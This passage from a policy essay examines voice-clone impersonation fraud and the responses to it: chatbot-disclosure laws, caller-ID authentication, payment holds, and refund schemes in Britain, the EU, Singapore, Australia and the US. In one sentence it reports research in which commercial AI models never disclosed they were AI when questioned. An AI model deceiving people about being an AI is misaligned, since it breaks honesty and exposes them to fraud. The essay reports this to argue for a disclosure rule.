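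Marking genuine material, as with the verified headlines, avoids part of this problem. A news agency or bank can sign its own videos, and people can learn to expect its signature. A missing mark is informative only when nearly every honest source uses one, as with marker lamps on cars.

### Bots that must say they are bots

Under Article 50, a company must also design its AI system so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives customer-service chatbots as an example.

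Some American states have gone further for companion chatbots. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of a conversation that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the chatbot is a person, and reminders every three hours for users the operator knows to be children. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California allows people who are harmed to sue.

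In these laws, the notice protects users less than the required procedure does. Students in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues grew closer to their partner even when they knew it was an AI, and Sewell Setzer's app also had a notice. The procedure at least makes the company plan for users in danger.

Fraudsters won't disclose that they are using a bot, so the duty to disclose has to fall on a company they depend on. The commercial models that Gressel and colleagues questioned never disclosed that they were AI. Lawmakers could require developers to train commercial models to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether they are AI. Fraudsters could switch to an open model, and even a compliant model may struggle to tell a sincere question from a line in a game or story. But the rule would make it harder for anyone still using a commercial model to pass it off as a person.

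### What phone networks can check

Since 2021, American regulators have required large phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN, a system for authenticating callers' numbers, on the internet-based parts of their networks. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature and one of three ratings. The top rating means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. The middle rating means it knows only the customer, and the lowest means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature, and the recipient's phone may then show that the number is verified.

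The rating's accuracy depends on the company that gives it. In January 2024, Lingo Telecom gave the top rating to the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, which displayed the number of someone who hadn't made them. It later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. A genuine business that places calls through several providers can also get a low rating.

Verifying a number also doesn't show who is speaking. Del Mastro's caller used a number she didn't know, and authentication would at best have confirmed that the number was really his. The system mainly helps when a fraudster displays the daughter's number. It reduces privacy only slightly, since the phone company already knows which customer is calling.

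After the New Hampshire calls, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use one in automated calls. The FCC also fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. A caller demanding a ransom will ignore the consent rule, but the ruling gives the regulator a basis for acting against mass callers. Blocking every synthetic voice would be a mistake, because some people who have lost their voice to illness speak through a clone of it.

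According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), the EU's new Payment Services Regulation would give phone and internet companies a broader duty, requiring them to take measures to detect and stop impersonation fraud on their networks, including faked numbers and email addresses. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December 2026, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so not before autumn 2028.

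Phones can also analyse what a caller says. Google's Pixel phones have a feature that listens for patterns typical of fraud, such as a demand for gift cards, and warns the user during the call. The analysis runs on the phone, so the conversation isn't sent to Google's servers. When Google introduced the feature, it was off by default, beeped to let the other person know it was on, and didn't monitor calls from saved contacts. Exempting contacts protects the privacy of families and friends, but a fraudster who displays the daughter's number looks like a saved contact. To catch these calls, the feature depends on the phone network to stop callers from displaying false numbers.

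Because software that detects fraudulent calls raises false alarms, it is safer to require phones to warn users about flagged calls than to cut those calls off. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 calls from unknown numbers are frauds, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine calls. It would flag about 29 calls, of which nine would be frauds. Cutting off every flagged call would end more than two genuine conversations for each fraud stopped.

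### Platforms that carry the adverts

Many frauds never involve a phone call. In the first half of 2026, 58% of British authorised push payment frauds, in which the victim sends the money, began on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, according to figures from the trade body UK Finance summarised in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Each channel accounted for a third of the money lost. UK Finance's *Fraud Report 2026 press release* (2026) puts the phone networks' share of losses in 2025 at 28%.

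The banks' trade body wants others to share the cost. It is asking for verified sellers on online marketplaces, stronger duties on platforms that carry high-risk advertising, and possibly financial contributions from technology and phone companies. In December, PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reported that the European Commission had accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. A platform can't judge every message between users, but it can find out who is paying for an advert.

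### Holding a payment

A bank doesn't see the advert or the call, but it can stop the payment. Once the money leaves, banks recover little of it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 more hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The planned EU regulation focuses on spending limits. Customers will be able to set a maximum for each payment method, and a request by app or phone to raise it will take effect after four hours by default. Customers may switch off this delay, but that change is also delayed, so a fraudster can't talk someone through it in one call.

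Holding suspicious payments delays a lot of honest customers' money because fraud is such a small share of what is sent. Frontier Economics estimates that fraud took about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, after the refund rules began. Suppose a bank catches 60% of the fraud by holding the riskiest 0.5% of the money sent. For every £1 million, it would hold £5,000, of which about £70 was going to criminals, so it would delay roughly £70 of honest money for each fraudulent pound it caught. That is tolerable if customers only have to take a phone call from the bank, but not if they miss a house purchase. Frontier Economics found that the extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and found no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less.

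Some banks also call the customer, which specialist staff described to the researchers as "breaking the spell". The call gives a person on the phone with a fraudster something close to a second opinion.

### How refunds work in Britain

In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to refund customers who are tricked into sending a payment. Seers, reporting for Reuters, describes it as the only country with such a rule. Customers claim from their own bank, which must normally refund them within five business days. The bank that received the money then pays half of the refund. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000, a cap that covers over 99% of eligible claims.

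A British mother who sent £4,000 to a UK account after hearing her daughter's cloned voice would normally get at least £3,900 back, with the two banks each paying about £1,950. The scheme wouldn't cover her if she had sent the money abroad, as Del Mastro did. It also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and payments by larger companies. A bank can refuse to reimburse someone who didn't take enough care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning, unless their vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

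Making the receiving bank pay half was the biggest change. Fraudsters need accounts to collect money, and before 2024 the banks holding those accounts generally lost nothing. Frontier Economics compared fraud after the rule with fraud in 2023. Among the five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud relative to their size, the fraud rate fell by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by at most 23%, and at some it didn't fall.

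Firms with unusually high rates would probably have moved towards the average anyway, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. But falls of more than half are large, and firms told the researchers that the new liability had driven their spending. One described a review led by its chief executive, after which its losses were about 50% below forecast.

The value of these frauds on Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. Banks refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%. The higher refund rate offset the fall in losses, so the banks' total refund bill didn't change and the whole £73 million saving went to customers. However, banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork.

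That leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million, but some of the fraud may have moved to payments abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover. Reported losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, and if frauds that victims hadn't yet reported fell in line with the rest, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The researchers think the true effect is probably positive because fraud would otherwise have grown, partly through AI, but they couldn't measure what would have happened without the rule.

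But UK Finance counted 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026, up 25% on a year earlier, and losses rose 22% to £316 million. Frontier Economics attributed a similar rise in 2025 to investment frauds that victims had discovered late, since UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it rather than when the fraud happens. That explanation fits advance-fee frauds less well, because victims tend to notice them sooner, and those cases more than doubled. Refunds seem to have kept fraud lower than it would otherwise have been, but not to have stopped it from growing again.

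How much a victim gets back still depends on the bank. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% of losses, partly because firms recorded cases differently. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others never used that reason. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) planned to consult in December 2026 on clearer guidance about the care expected of customers, and on yearly data about the platforms and services that fraudsters use. Decisions are due in May 2027.

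### Refunds elsewhere

The planned EU rule covers a narrower case. If a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank, using a number or address that appears to be the bank's, the bank must refund the full amount, provided the customer tells it promptly and reports the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it must prove any claim that the customer was grossly negligent. The rule does not require a refund for someone who pays a stranger posing as a relative. Portuguese police say takeovers of WhatsApp accounts, which criminals use for that kind of fraud, have nearly tripled since September.

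According to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*, payments that customers were tricked into making accounted for €74.8 million of losses in Ireland, where the EU rule will apply. That was more than 45% of payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024. The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026) reports that over 10% of the population said they had been victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019.

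Singapore assigns scam losses according to fault. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, a bank that has neglected its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts, bears the whole loss. If the bank has met its duties but the phone company hasn't, the phone company pays. If both have complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers phishing in which a victim enters login details on a fake site, but not payments the victim made knowingly. For those, a separate law lets the police order banks to block transfers by someone who refuses to believe they are being defrauded.

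Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, also relies on duties. It allows the government to require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent and disrupt scams, with heavy fines for breaches. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that broke its duties, but refunds are not automatic, and Independent Australia's *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement* argues that many victims still bear the cost.

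In the United States, federal law limits a customer's losses when a thief makes an electronic payment from their account, but it gives no general right to a refund when the customer was tricked into sending the payment. Some victims still get their money back. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) reports that the full-recovery rate was 22 percentage points higher among people who reported to their bank than among those who reported elsewhere, though people may be more likely to go to their bank when they have reason to expect a refund.

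| Place | Who pays, if the rule applies | A parent who transfers money to a false relative |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Covered up to £85,000 for domestic payments |
| European Union (not yet in force) | The customer's bank | Not covered |
| Singapore | The bank or phone company that neglected its duties | Not covered |
| Australia | A firm that broke its duties | Only if she can show a breach |
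| United States | Usually the customer | No general right to a refund |

### Who should bear the loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that person then has a reason to do so. Refusing a refund to a parent who pays a fake kidnapper would not make her more careful, even though on a narrow view she could have avoided the loss most cheaply, by ringing her daughter, which takes a minute. She believes that her child is in a kidnapper's hands, so she already has the strongest possible reason to get the decision right. Bank managers, who work in an office with a year's fraud figures in front of them, do respond to liability, as the receiving banks in Britain showed.

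British figures so far don't show customers taking less care because someone else will pay, as banks warn they will. PSR (2026) reports that banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the refund scheme's first 18 months, with no sign of the share rising. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because banks told Frontier Economics that the rule on care is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Also, only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey knew that the scheme existed, so most weren't counting on a refund when they paid. Customers could become less careful as more of them learn about it. The banks' objection applies more to someone buying a suspiciously cheap phone online than to a parent paying a false kidnapper, whose decision doesn't depend on being insured.

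What counts as carelessness will also change. Trusting a daughter's voice was reasonable in 2019. As stories about voice clones spread, a bank could argue that anyone who still does so in 2026 is careless. That would punish people for a change they could not observe. A fairer test would be whether the bank warned the customer that the particular payment looked like a false family emergency and offered an easy way to check. If it did both and the customer went ahead anyway, refusing some of the refund is easier to defend.

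Refunds are also a form of insurance that careful customers help to pay for. British banks refunded £249.6 million in the year to March 2026. If they passed on the whole cost, it would come to about £4.50 for each British adult. In return, a person who makes one mistake under pressure isn't ruined. Large companies have less claim to this protection because they can afford a second person to approve payments, and the British scheme excludes them.

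The weakness of the British arrangement is that only payment firms pay for refunds. PSR itself says that technology and phone companies must play their part, and some of the people Frontier Economics interviewed argued that the rule doesn't cover the firms best placed to stop fraud at its source. A network that signs a false number, or a platform that keeps running an advert after being warned about it, currently contributes nothing. Singapore's approach covers phone companies but leaves the victim with the loss if the companies involved have followed the rules.

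Lawmakers could combine the two. The customer's bank would refund the victim within days, as in Britain, and then recover a share from any phone company or platform that had neglected a specific duty. The victim wouldn't have to prove whose fault it was, because the companies would dispute that among themselves, and they can afford to. Voice-cloning services would be the hardest to include, because somebody would have to show which one made the voice. A watermark in the audio could identify the service if the victim had recorded the call, but few people record a call when they believe they are talking to a relative.
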